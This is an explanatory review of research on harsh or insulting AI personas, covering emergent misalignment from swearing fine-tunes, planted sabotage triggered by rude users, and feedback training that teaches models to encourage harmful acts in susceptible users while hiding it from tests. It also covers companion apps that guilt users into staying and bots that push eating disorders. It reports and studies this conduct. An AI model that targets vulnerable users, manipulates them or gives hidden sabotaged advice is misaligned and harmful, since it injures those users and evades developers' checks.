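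The post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes an experiment in training a model to swear. One model wrote about random Wikipedia topics, and another added swearing without changing the facts. Two models checked the results and rejected any that were hostile to the reader. Llama 3.1 8B was then trained on about 2,000 of the remaining replies, and a control model was trained on the polite originals.

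An automated judge gave many of the swearing model's answers low scores, even after the author told it to ignore bad language. So the author read the 75 worst-rated answers and found that 10 were clearly malicious and two were merely selfish. The control model produced no malicious answers. Because the 75 were the worst-rated answers, they don't show how often the model was malicious overall, but the 10 malicious ones suggest that some of the change went beyond style.

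Most of the other answers sounded like a person who swears a lot. When a user said they were bored, the model crudely told them not to be a coward about it, then offered to help. The judge gave this reply zero out of 100, which seems too harsh. Still, the insult went beyond the training text, which contained swearing about encyclopaedia topics but had been filtered to exclude hostility to readers. A developer who trains an assistant only to swear might therefore get one that abuses users.

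This experiment was small, and the swearing model was also less coherent, so some of its odd answers may reflect lost ability rather than bad values. *megasilverfist's shortform*, a follow-up by the same author, reports that swearing models differ internally from other misaligned models. If so, a method that detects or repairs one kind of misalignment might not work on the other. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes some misalignment after training on crude but harmless text, which suggests that swearing isn't a special case.

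### Habits learned from sarcastic characters

A model can also learn habits from fiction, even when it isn't asked to play the characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people giving advice. In one version, half had a polite, helpful adviser and half had a sarcastic but helpful one. When told not to do something, one kind of adviser started talking about bees and the other about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn.

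The researchers then told the ordinary assistant not to do something and recorded which animal it mentioned. It picked up the polite adviser's habit more often than the sarcastic one's. The gap was widest, about 50% versus 10%, when the other adviser was dismissive and unhelpful.

However, the model had also learned the sarcastic adviser's habit. When the researchers added a system prompt that told it to speak in a "highly sarcastic, eye rolling style" but didn't mention animals, the pattern reversed and the sarcastic adviser's animal became more common. A request for sarcasm can therefore bring out other behaviour the model has learned to associate with sarcastic people.

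Other styles can have the same effect as sarcasm. In another version, the rival adviser was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended each reply in French. Prompting the assistant to use sarcasm and lists made that adviser's habit the more common one, and so did prompting it to use French and lists without sarcasm. The more the assistant resembled a character, the more it tended to share that character's habits.

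The researchers also wrote stories in which advisers who had been insulted began giving subtly dangerous advice in a friendly tone. After training on 6,000 stories that included 100 of these, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. This matters for harsh personas because some people who seek them out, like the visitors who try to out-bully Alice, are rude in return. The researchers planted the sabotage, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary training produces it. In a separate test with the harmless animal habits, the effect was much weaker when they mixed the stories into more ordinary training text.

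### Side effects that votes don't measure

Preference learning has no built-in way to detect these side effects. A rater who compares two roasts doesn't see how training on her vote will change someone else's medical advice. A personalised reward model has the same limitation, because it scores only the reply it is given. Even if it predicted the novelist's taste perfectly, training on its scores could make the assistant less accurate or less kind in conversations that nobody had rated.

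Limiting harshness to certain requests may help, but only if the model learns that limit. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to show a trait in one subject also showed it in others, including health and car maintenance. A model trained to criticise drafts harshly might therefore also be harsh with someone asking about a rash. *Story Imprinting* is more hopeful, since GPT-4.1 sabotaged only rude users. But Kimi-K2.6, after training on 2,000 sabotage stories, also recommended the unsafe option to polite users in 2.8% to 9.6% of cases, depending on the scenario.

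Developers can limit who is exposed to the side effects by choosing how to make the assistant harsh.

| Method | Who may get side effects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Users with the instruction | Delete it |
| Switchable adapter | Users who have it turned on | Turn it off |
| Training the shared model | Potentially everyone | Retrain or restore an earlier version |

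It is probably best to start with a prompt, though prompts can also have side effects. When Ibrahim and colleagues prompted models to be warm instead of training them, the loss of accuracy was generally smaller and less consistent, but it still reached 14 points in one model when users stated wrong beliefs. An adapter protects people who haven't asked for harshness, but the novelist would get its full effects whenever it was on. If she left it on after working on her chapter and asked about her medication, she would be relying on a model that nobody had checked for medical questions.

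Adapters may be worth the extra risk if prompts produce poor criticism. An automated judge rated replies from Maiya and colleagues' trained models more coherent than replies from prompted models in about 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma. These were small models, and a current model might follow a sarcastic prompt much better.

To test harshness directly, researchers could rewrite one set of sound criticisms in gentle, cold and contemptuous styles and train a separate copy of the same model on each version. They would then compare the copies' accuracy, sycophancy and treatment of users who hadn't asked for harshness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a related design, rewriting risky advice in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English and poetry to test whether a style can spread without the bad values. *Not All Misalignment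 Is Alike* (2026) has a useful scoring rule for such experiments, which counts only changes that appear outside the subject of the training and aren't simply lost ability. People should also read a good sample of the answers, because automated judges have trouble telling a rude reply from a malicious one.

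## How a taste for harshness can lead to manipulation or degradation

Even if training an assistant to be harsh had no side effects, giving people the harshness they reward could still harm some of them. Training on user approval may teach an assistant to exploit the users who are easiest to influence. An assistant may also change a user's taste and then satisfy the new taste, mix cruelty with affection to keep her talking, or confirm a belief that is hurting her. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and very little of it comes from experiments on harshness.

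| How the harm would happen | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training finds susceptible users | Experiments on models with simulated users | No real users |
| The assistant changes the taste it satisfies | Mathematical theory and a month-long randomised trial | The trial varied warmth, not cruelty |
| Cruelty alternates with affection | Experiments on single manipulative messages | No alternation |
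| Insults confirm a harmful belief | Cases, chat logs and simulated conversations | No measure of what happened to users |

### Training that finds susceptible users

By 2024, companies were increasingly interested in training assistants directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which cost almost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the effects of this training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from replies that got a thumbs-down.

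In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. When users rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them. When only 2% of users rewarded it, the model still learned to encourage those users, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The background descriptions of the 2% hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report that the targeting didn't depend on those particular hints.

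The ratings of the other 98% would have outweighed those of the susceptible users if the model had to treat everyone alike. Suppose good advice gets a thumbs-up from 70% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% and 90%, respectively. Giving everyone good advice earns a thumbs-up 69.2% of the time, and encouraging everyone earns one only 11.6% of the time. But a model that can tell the groups apart and encourages only the susceptible users earns one 70.4% of the time, which the company would see as a small improvement in its average rating.

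The same thing could happen with insults. A novelist who is enjoying a roast and a novelist who believes she has no talent might both give an insult a thumbs-up. If their messages show which is which, training can teach the assistant to joke with one and tell the other to give up. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if developers train a separate version for each user, because the model then wouldn't have to identify the user.

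The harmful behavior was also hard to detect. When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the resulting models scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but not in one where the assistant had to book tickets and the booking tool failed. There, filtering led the assistant to talk users out of the trip instead of lying that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers let the therapy model reason privately before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. A model that had learned to berate people could presumably justify that as tough love.

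The users were simulated and the models were small, though the harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew a few months later supports the worry about training on clicks, but not the more specific claim about targeting, because the updated model flattered users in general.

### Changing the taste it satisfies

So far we have assumed that users' tastes stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when an AI can change them. In its mathematical model, each AI action affects both the world and what the person wants next, so the person may score the same action differently at different times.

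In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. Showing him the first one lowers his approval of the AI by 100 points but makes him a believer, and each one after that raises it by 100. By the third, an AI that adds up his approval at each step gets a higher total by converting him than by leaving him alone.

The same could happen with insults instead of conspiracy theories. The novelist might hate the first few insults, get used to them and eventually give gentler replies a thumbs-down. Her later votes would be sincere, but the assistant would have helped to produce them.

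Using her votes from a different time doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims for an AI, including these four.

| Whose judgement the AI tries to satisfy | How this could go wrong for the novelist |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Hers at the start | It holds her to a request she has outgrown |
| Hers at the end | It can win her over by any means first |
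| Hers about the next reply only | It ignores harm that takes longer to appear |

All eight aims either risk unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious. The most careful aim allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI, which sometimes leaves doing nothing as the only option.

Not all influence is bad. A demanding tutor might teach the novelist to value criticism she once resented, yet a mathematical model can represent this the same way as a bully teaching her to expect insults. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, where the influence can seem desirable if the same numbers describe a different situation. The novelist's approval afterwards can't settle whether a change was good for her, so someone has to make that judgment.

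Their paper contains no data on users, but *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,028 British adults. The trial used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it writes. Multiplying the vector by a larger or smaller number makes a trait stronger or weaker, and users can't easily override it with what they write. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included humour, simulated emotion and signs of caring about the user. Each participant talked to one of five randomly assigned versions of the model, from cold and formal to very friendly, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

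In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. But over the month, people with the friendlier versions were on average about six points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of it they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They scored no better than the others on measures of emotional and social health.

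Kirk and colleagues also found that attachment rose while liking fell for 23% of participants, which they treat as a sign of dependence. That figure alone proves little, since 28% would show this pattern if changes in liking and attachment were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects, there was one more for every 11 people.

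An assistant can make people want it more without measurably benefiting them. People found the colder versions more engaging as the weeks went on, but those versions weren't cruel. It is therefore unknown whether insults can also make people want an assistant more without benefiting them. If a jealous, insulting boyfriend character makes someone attached, his affection may be the main reason.

### Keeping people from leaving

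A companion could also alternate between harshness and affection. It might insult a user, then apologise and tell her that nobody understands her the way it does. If she can't predict when it will be kind, she may keep talking, hoping the next message will be.

The closest evidence is about how companion apps respond when people try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o chat with six popular apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Five apps responded manipulatively to 37% of the farewells on average. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret, and others refused to let the user go. The sixth, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, never responded manipulatively.

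De Freitas and colleagues point out that companies profit when people stay longer. But on three of the apps in their audit, GPT-4o talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a possessive character may cling to the user because he is written that way, so the audit can't show how much of the behaviour companies intended.

ParentsTogether Action (2025), a campaign group, found similar behaviour when researchers used Character.AI through accounts registered to children. They logged 173 instances of what they classed as emotional manipulation and addiction. Some bots demanded more time with the child or said they had felt abandoned while the child was away. The researchers were looking for this behaviour, so their results show that it occurred but not how often real children encountered it.

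De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such messages work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could leave or keep chatting. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read a short exchange with a similar ending and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
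|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claim that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain why the manipulative replies drew more messages. People did not stay out of enjoyment. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of users repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. A developer who rewarded an assistant for longer conversations would be treating messages sent out of irritation or politeness as signs of success.

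The results also suggest that open coercion hurts a company's business. People who saw the companion grab the user's arm were much more likely to say they would quit. Some participants in the first experiment later described the chatbot on Reddit as clingy or possessive, and one compared it to an abusive former partner. The hint kept people longest and didn't make them more likely to say they would quit, so a company seeking engagement would have little reason to choose cruelty. But someone who had grown attached over several months might react differently from a new user after 15 minutes.

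None of these experiments alternated cruelty with affection. De Freitas and colleagues tested single messages, and Kirk and colleagues gave each participant the same degree of friendliness all month. A direct test would compare a companion that switched unpredictably between cruelty and affection with one that was equally harsh and kind overall but predictable. This would be hard to run ethically with lonely or depressed people, who are probably most at risk.

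### Insults that confirm a harmful belief

People with a low opinion of themselves sometimes seek out criticism that matches it, and a chatbot can supply as much as they want. *Character Flaws*, a report by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, describes an example from early 2025. Members of online eating-disorder communities had built "meanspo" bots, short for "mean inspiration", which insult users to pressure them into eating less. One had more than 15,000 chats. Other bots acted as strict coaches that demanded increasingly extreme behaviour.

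Futurism showed similar conversations to Kendrin Sonneville, who researches eating-disorder prevention at the University of Michigan. She said that people who look for these bots are probably already at high risk, and that messages encouraging rigid thinking about food could make disordered thinking seem normal to them. What the bots tell people to do supports her concern, but neither she nor Graphika measured what happened to users. Erin McAweeney, Graphika's director of intelligence, said in a later company post (Graphika, 2025) that she had also found chatbots that supported people and discouraged harmful behaviour.

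Friendly personas can also cause this kind of harm. Graphika found "buddy" bots that claimed to be fasting along with the user and cheered her on, endorsing the same dangerous idea as the bullying bots.

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, found that Replika, a popular companion app, can be harmful while sounding friendly. They had a language model play nine vulnerable people, including some with depression or an eating disorder, and collected 1,674 of Replika's replies. An automated classifier labeled 15.2% of the replies harmful, rising to 62.5% when simulated users with an eating disorder talked about compensating for food they had eaten. Replika's replies were mostly curious and caring and hardly ever disapproving, so a rule against insults would have missed nearly all of the harmful ones.

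Companions can also be abusive themselves. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) analysed 35,390 conversation excerpts and found verbal abuse, harassment and attempts at control, but left the effects on users to later research. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 30,000 conversations from screenshots posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. The chatbots played along with about 45% of users' harassing messages and about 60–70% of their violent or sexual ones. These figures are rough because the automated classifier that produced them matched human judgements only 61% of the time.

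Chu and colleagues conclude that users usually start the abuse, but their own counts make this less certain. In the opening turn of the screenshot, harassing language came from the user in 827 cases and from the chatbot in 679. People usually posted only about five turns, so the opening turn may have been a response to something the screenshot left out. People also tend to share shocking or funny exchanges, so we can't use the screenshots to estimate how common abuse is in ordinary use.

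*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) lists harms that researchers could look for, including helplessness, depression and loss of confidence. Following users over time would show whether any of these increase after a companion insults them. Chat logs can't show this because they don't record what happens to users after the conversation ends.

### When obeying a request for insults is sycophantic

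A meanspo bot is very harsh but hardly challenging. The user already believes that her body is unacceptable and that she should eat less, and the bot affirms both beliefs. This is sycophancy in the wider sense because those beliefs harm her, even if she asked for the insults.

Carroll and colleagues describe a gentler case, in which a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user called Charlie while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. If it keeps serving those preferences, it may encourage the same thinking even when he would otherwise have started to question it. A harsh version of the chatbot could tell him every day that he is a failure because he once rewarded it for saying so.

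We can tell harsh criticism from harsh flattery by asking whether the reply would change if the facts did. Suppose the novelist asks for brutal feedback and the assistant attacks her for opening with eighteen pages of rain. It is judging the chapter if it would have told her just as bluntly that a faster opening worked, but it is only agreeing with her if it would have called any chapter worthless because she seemed to want that. Developers could check this by submitting a good chapter and a bad one with the same despairing message.

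A roast is different again, because when the novelist and the assistant both treat an insult as a joke, the assistant isn't claiming that she can't write, so there is no belief to affirm. The roast becomes sycophantic if she takes the insult as a real judgment of her writing and the assistant goes along with that. A thumbs-up looks the same in either case, and a sycophancy test that checks only for praise would flag neither.

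### The case for cruel fiction

People have good reasons to want cruel characters. Domination is a common theme in fiction, including among Character.AI's popular characters, and someone who enjoys it in a story may not want it elsewhere. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson found that characters on 16 platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of test questions, compared with 17.7% for ordinary models. They still don't want to remove every unsafe conversation, because a fictional world of only inoffensive characters "would lack depth".

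Role-play can also give people control they lack in real life. The user can rewrite a scene, answer a bully back or close the app. Some Character.AI users say role-play has brought them relief or helped them recover. These personal accounts don't establish an average benefit, but the evidence of lasting harm from role-play is also thin. Graphika found dangerous bots but didn't follow their users, and Juneja and Lomidze simulated their vulnerable users. In the Reddit discussions that Chu and colleagues studied, people often treated abusive replies as a joke. The abuse may not have harmed them, or they may have come to see it as normal.

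The lack of evidence is a reason not to treat a taste for cruel characters as a symptom, though it doesn't prove that they are safe, since people badly hurt by a companion may not post about it. A character is more concerning when its demands reach outside the story. If the novelist asks the assistant to play Mara's cruel father, the father can forbid Mara to eat dinner without affecting whether the novelist eats. But Graphika found a "toxic boyfriend" character that encouraged the user, rather than someone in the story, not to eat as part of the romance.

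## Offering harshness with consent and limits

A company could ask users before offering harshness and limit what they can agree to. Refusing to offer it at all would avoid these risks, but people who enjoy a roast or a cruel character would lose something they value, and some would move to apps with fewer safeguards. Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to get consent and set limits, but there is very little evidence on how well any of them works.

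### The case for antagonistic AI

Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) argued in *Antagonistic AI* that rude, confrontational or disagreeable systems can sometimes be good for people. An antagonistic AI might be the user's opponent in a game, argue against her ideas (mostly challenge), or attack her behaviour, looks or character (mostly harshness).

The researchers first tried harsh personas on themselves. One found that a system called Debbie Downer, which harshly criticised every idea, improved their brainstorming, and kept using it for work. Another described a personal difficulty to a flippant model. It asked why they were even thinking about it, and they put the phone down and did something else. But a persona that attacks whatever the user suggests will also attack good decisions, as when Llama 2 told one of the researchers that quitting smoking was "a stupid idea".

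They then ran a two-hour workshop with 17 people, mostly men, recruited through university mailing lists and personal contacts. Participants described how AI systems usually behave, then described the opposite behavior and suggested where it might help. Five teams then had 45 minutes to design a product. "Holmes.ai" would step in when someone was about to overspend on takeaway. A "Coming-Out Assistant" would let young LGBTQ+ people rehearse hostile reactions. "Tough Love" would give brutal feedback at work, perhaps using brain sensors to choose when.

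Cai and colleagues proposed seven possible benefits: resilience, catharsis, entertainment, growth, self-reflection, stronger ideas and social bonding. They didn't test any of them. The products were imaginary, there was no polite version for comparison, and the paper acknowledges that a speculative workshop can't support firm conclusions about effects. When they asked GPT-4 to attack a draft as antagonistically as possible, it produced much the same criticism. They felt defensive, then revised the paper, but a polite reviewer could have pointed out the missing evidence just as well.

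The paper sets three conditions for responsible use. Consent means users opt in, know what to expect and can stop at any time. Context means considering the user's mood and situation, since a system that helps someone one day may hurt them the next. Framing means giving the hostility a purpose or a story, such as a rehearsal for a difficult conversation. Cai and colleagues suspect that the benefits come from the user being in control, which fits Rozin's idea of benign masochism.

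Some of the techniques they list are hard to reconcile with those conditions. Two examples are manipulation, including gaslighting and guilt-tripping, and an "oscillating" interaction that switches between hostility and cooperation to create uncertainty. If alternating cruelty and kindness makes a companion harder to leave, agreeing to it at the start isn't much protection.

*Artificial Sweeteners* (Winecoff, 2025) supports thoughtful pushback that users have consented to, but not a merely snarky chatbot, because people may stop using one that always seems to be picking a fight. Winecoff also argues that clinicians and patients should help design any such system for people with mental health problems. The workshop had no designated clinician or patient group.

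### Provocation without insults

An assistant can provoke thought without being rude. In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Microsoft researcher Sarkar proposes an AI "provocateur" that questions the user's report instead of writing it. It asks where the arguments are weak, what assumptions they depend on and whether the report is worth writing at all. Sarkar warns that constant criticism would frustrate people, and suggests moving some of it out of the chat. A word processor could map an argument and mark the claims that lack evidence.

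A timeline beside the novelist's chapter could show her eighteen pages with no events. She would see the problem without anyone having to be blunt.

This is also a proposal, though Sarkar cites encouraging precedents. In older research on computer-assisted learning, software that periodically asked students questions about a text produced lasting gains in reading comprehension. In another study, a chatbot assigned to criticise led to better ideas in a design exercise. Sarkar notes that classroom results may not carry over to professional work, and nobody yet knows how many provocations to show or how often.

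### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says a model should generally agree to roast a user who asks, because the policy against abusing users ranks below rules that no user can override, such as the rule against helping to build a bomb.

Other defaults also differ in how easily users can change them. Tone can shift in response to hints, but truthfulness and objectivity should change only on an explicit instruction. If the novelist swears a lot, the assistant may use coarser language without being asked, but it shouldn't change its verdict on her chapter. Users can also steer the assistant's point of view within safety limits, which presumably includes casting it as a villain.

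In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision organised around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, leaving style more to users' preferences. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged, so the roast example probably still holds.

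The new text also covers requests that people may regret. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against optimising for "immediate approval", but also against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should point out what the user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to her. This works well when someone wants to write an angry email, but less well when a depressed person asks for insults, because depression can distort her judgment as much when she reconsiders as when she first asks.

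OpenAI says it aims to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time they spend without benefit. Users under 18 get extra safeguards, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers. These are all targets, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully meet them.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on ranked rules. Users can ask Claude for crude language or blunt, harsh feedback. A business building on Claude can't make it demean users in ways they wouldn't want, but it could still offer a roast to users who want one. Claude can play characters but, like an actor, should keep its own values. Anthropic also wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who is good for them, not out of compulsion.

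Both companies therefore allow users to unlock harshness, at least for some purposes. Neither approach settles how a model should distinguish users who want a joke from those who want their worst opinion of themselves confirmed.

### A design for optional harshness

These proposals and rules suggest a design with seven parts. The first is the default, which is that an assistant should challenge users when it has good reason to but shouldn't insult them. If the novelist simply asks for comments, the assistant tells her about page nineteen in a kind tone. The evidence for this part is fairly good. Cox and colleagues found that their polite chatbot was more persuasive than their bossy one, and in the three-way choice a polite but challenging assistant was about as popular as a neutral one.

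Insisting on honesty could be called paternalistic, since most people in that experiment chose the sycophantic assistant. But an honest assistant doesn't have to argue with everybody. It can listen sympathetically and object only to mistakes that matter, which would also address Sarkar's worry about constant criticism.

Harshness should start only when the user asks for it or picks a clearly labelled setting. If her past votes suggest she likes it, the assistant can ask whether she wants it, but it shouldn't turn harsh unless she agrees. Cai and colleagues recommend explaining the system beforehand and including reflections and warnings from earlier users. No experiment in the evidence so far compares people who chose harshness with people assigned to it, so the case for opt-in rests mainly on respect for the user and on the finding that people resist advice less when reminded that they can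 refuse it.

Opting in also takes effort, and many people who would enjoy harshness will never open a settings menu. A plain request should therefore be enough to get a single harsh reply. The assistant can give the longer explanation when someone wants to make harshness permanent.

The user also needs separate controls for manner and content, because "brutal" could refer to either. One could set how blunt the assistant is and the other how much it argues. Ibrahim and colleagues kept the tone instructions the same while varying how much their assistants agreed, so developers can separate the two at least roughly. No one has tested whether users would understand the controls, and each extra control makes more work for them.

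Cai and colleagues point out that someone who agrees to harsh challenges to her ideas hasn't agreed to attacks on her identity. The harsh setting should therefore apply only to the user's work unless she says otherwise.

Typing "stop" or pressing a button should end the harshness at once, with no parting insult and no demand for a reason. In the farewell experiments, people kept answering companions they were trying to leave, so the character shouldn't control the exit. Trained personas can also stay in character when told to drop the act, so the button should remove the persona's prompt or adapter instead of instructing it to stop. Cai and colleagues recommend an emergency stop and a debrief after intense sessions, but they concede that people who are free to quit can still get hurt. The people who most need the button may be the least likely to press it, and there is no direct evidence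 that a stop button reduces harm from a harsh chatbot.

Consent to a brutal review should cover only that review, and a lasting setting should expire unless the user renews it. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that under the October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not store a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says so. Preferences inferred from context also can't override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank.

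Suppose that each month, a tenth of the people who still want harshness stop wanting it but forget to turn it off. After six months, 47% of those who switched it on would be getting insults they no longer want. Asking every month whether to keep it on would hold that share to about 10% or less, provided people answered accurately. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody seems to have tested an expiry date for a harshness setting. Frequent reminders would annoy people who know what they like, so renewing should take one tap and shouldn't interrupt a story.

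Whatever settings a user chooses, the assistant should never encourage self-harm or starvation, sincerely tell her that she is worthless, pressure her to stay, or invent faults to sound severe. The bots that insulted people with eating disorders show why an explicit request doesn't justify such behavior. A good average rating doesn't justify it either, since it can hide harm to a few susceptible users.

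These examples support having a floor, but they don't show that any particular floor will work. Users can get around it by calling a sincere request a joke or a story. A broad floor would be paternalistic towards adults who can tell a joke or a story from something sincere, and enforcing it may require the assistant to draw conclusions about users' mental health. Cai and colleagues prefer to ask users whether they feel ready, partly because sensors and other automatic checks can misread them. Asking also collects less private information, though users can lie.

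### Rewarding what people value later

The last part of the design changes what developers train on. An instant vote mainly measures whether a reply pleased someone, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues about the April 2025 ChatGPT update. Developers could also ask users a few weeks later whether a reply had helped, then combine the answers:

combined score = (1 − w) × score now + w × score later

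Here w is the weight given to the later answer. This example reuses the novelist's four replies and their instant scores, and assumes that people who hadn't asked for harshness gave the later scores below.

| Reply | Score now | Score later | Combined, w = 0.2 | Combined, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle praise | 1.4 | −1.0 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Gentle criticism | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Harsh criticism | 0 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
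| Insults | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.90 | −0.75 |

Gentle criticism overtakes gentle praise once the later answer gets about 14% of the weight, while harsh criticism does so only at about 39%. Giving the later answer a modest weight could therefore reduce flattery without making the default assistant rude.

People who were badly hurt may have left before they can answer. Suppose harsh criticism helps 60% of writers and makes 40% give up. If half of the first group answers the later question but only 5% of the second does, 94% of the answers will be favourable. Developers would need to follow up with people who had left, which is harder and more intrusive. They would also have to keep each reply linked to a person for weeks.

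Users' later answers can also be gamed, because an assistant could earn approval by changing what the user wants. OpenAI's promise to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction is a good step, but no trial has shown that this kind of reward makes optional harshness safer.

### Three people who ask for harshness

The table shows how the design would treat three adults.

| | Novelist who wants a brutal review | Adult playing a bully romance | Depressed user who asks to hear she is worthless |
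|---|---|---|---|
| Manner | Harsh | Harsh, in character | Kind or plain |
| Content | Real faults and strengths | Whatever the plot needs | Questions about the belief |
| Target of harshness | The chapter | The user's character | None |
| How long consent lasts | One review | One story, with renewals | Consent can't unlock this |
| Question to ask later | Did the advice help? | Are you glad you spent the time? | One designed with clinicians and patients |

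The novelist is the easiest case. The assistant can tell her that no agent will read as far as the fire, provided that is a fair judgement of the chapter. If the opening is good, the assistant has to say so, even in a brutal review. When she pastes in chapter two the next day without instructions, the assistant returns to its usual kind manner. Specific criticism with a joke in it would probably suit her whether she wants jokes, corrections or both. The design can give her what she asked for, but there is no good evidence that she will revise better than she would after gentle criticism.

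The bully romance is harder, because constant safety checks would spoil the fiction. The platform should explain the story and the stop word at the start, then avoid interrupting. The character can sneer at the user's character, but he shouldn't tell the actual user to skip dinner or cut off her friends. When she says goodbye outside the story, the app should let her leave.

The genre also depends on cruelty giving way to affection. That alternation might make a companion hard to leave, but banning it would remove the plot. A more sensible approach is to let the writer or the user plan the shift to affection, and to avoid training the character on how long people stay. The platform could offer a debrief after an intense scene, but requiring one after every scene would drive people away. These measures don't address the user who grows unhappily attached over several months and sincerely renews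 her consent each time. Asking the later question might identify some of these cases but would miss others.

The depressed user meets most of the formal conditions for consent, since she is an adult, has asked explicitly, and can stop. The assistant should still refuse to agree that she is worthless, because agreeing would be a harsh form of flattery, confirming a belief that hurts her. Gushing praise may not help either, since self-verification theory predicts that she will find it unsettling. The assistant might do better to say plainly that it won't call her worthless, then ask what happened today. If she mentions suicide or self-harm, it should direct her to a crisis service.

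Her request may look just like a joke. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests for insults are sincere like hers and the other 980 are jokes. A detector that catches 90% of the sincere requests but also flags 10% of the jokes would flag 18 people who need care and 98 who are joking. About 84% of the people it flagged would be joking, and it would still miss two who need care.

Refusing everyone flagged would therefore be heavy-handed. One light question, such as whether she wants a roast or is having a bad day, barely inconveniences the jokers and gives the others a chance to answer honestly. Some will lie, and some will go to an app without limits. That is a reason to refuse kindly and keep talking, but it doesn't justify insulting her.

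### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, broadly those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A bully-romance app fits that description more clearly than a writing assistant. The operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm and refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

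The statute doesn't ban insults or require opt-in, expiry dates or separate controls. Its crisis provisions may not cover the depressed user if she asks to hear that she is worthless but never mentions self-harm. An early draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, which might have covered a companion that showed affection between insults. Legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

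Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort behaviour in a similarly harmful way. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

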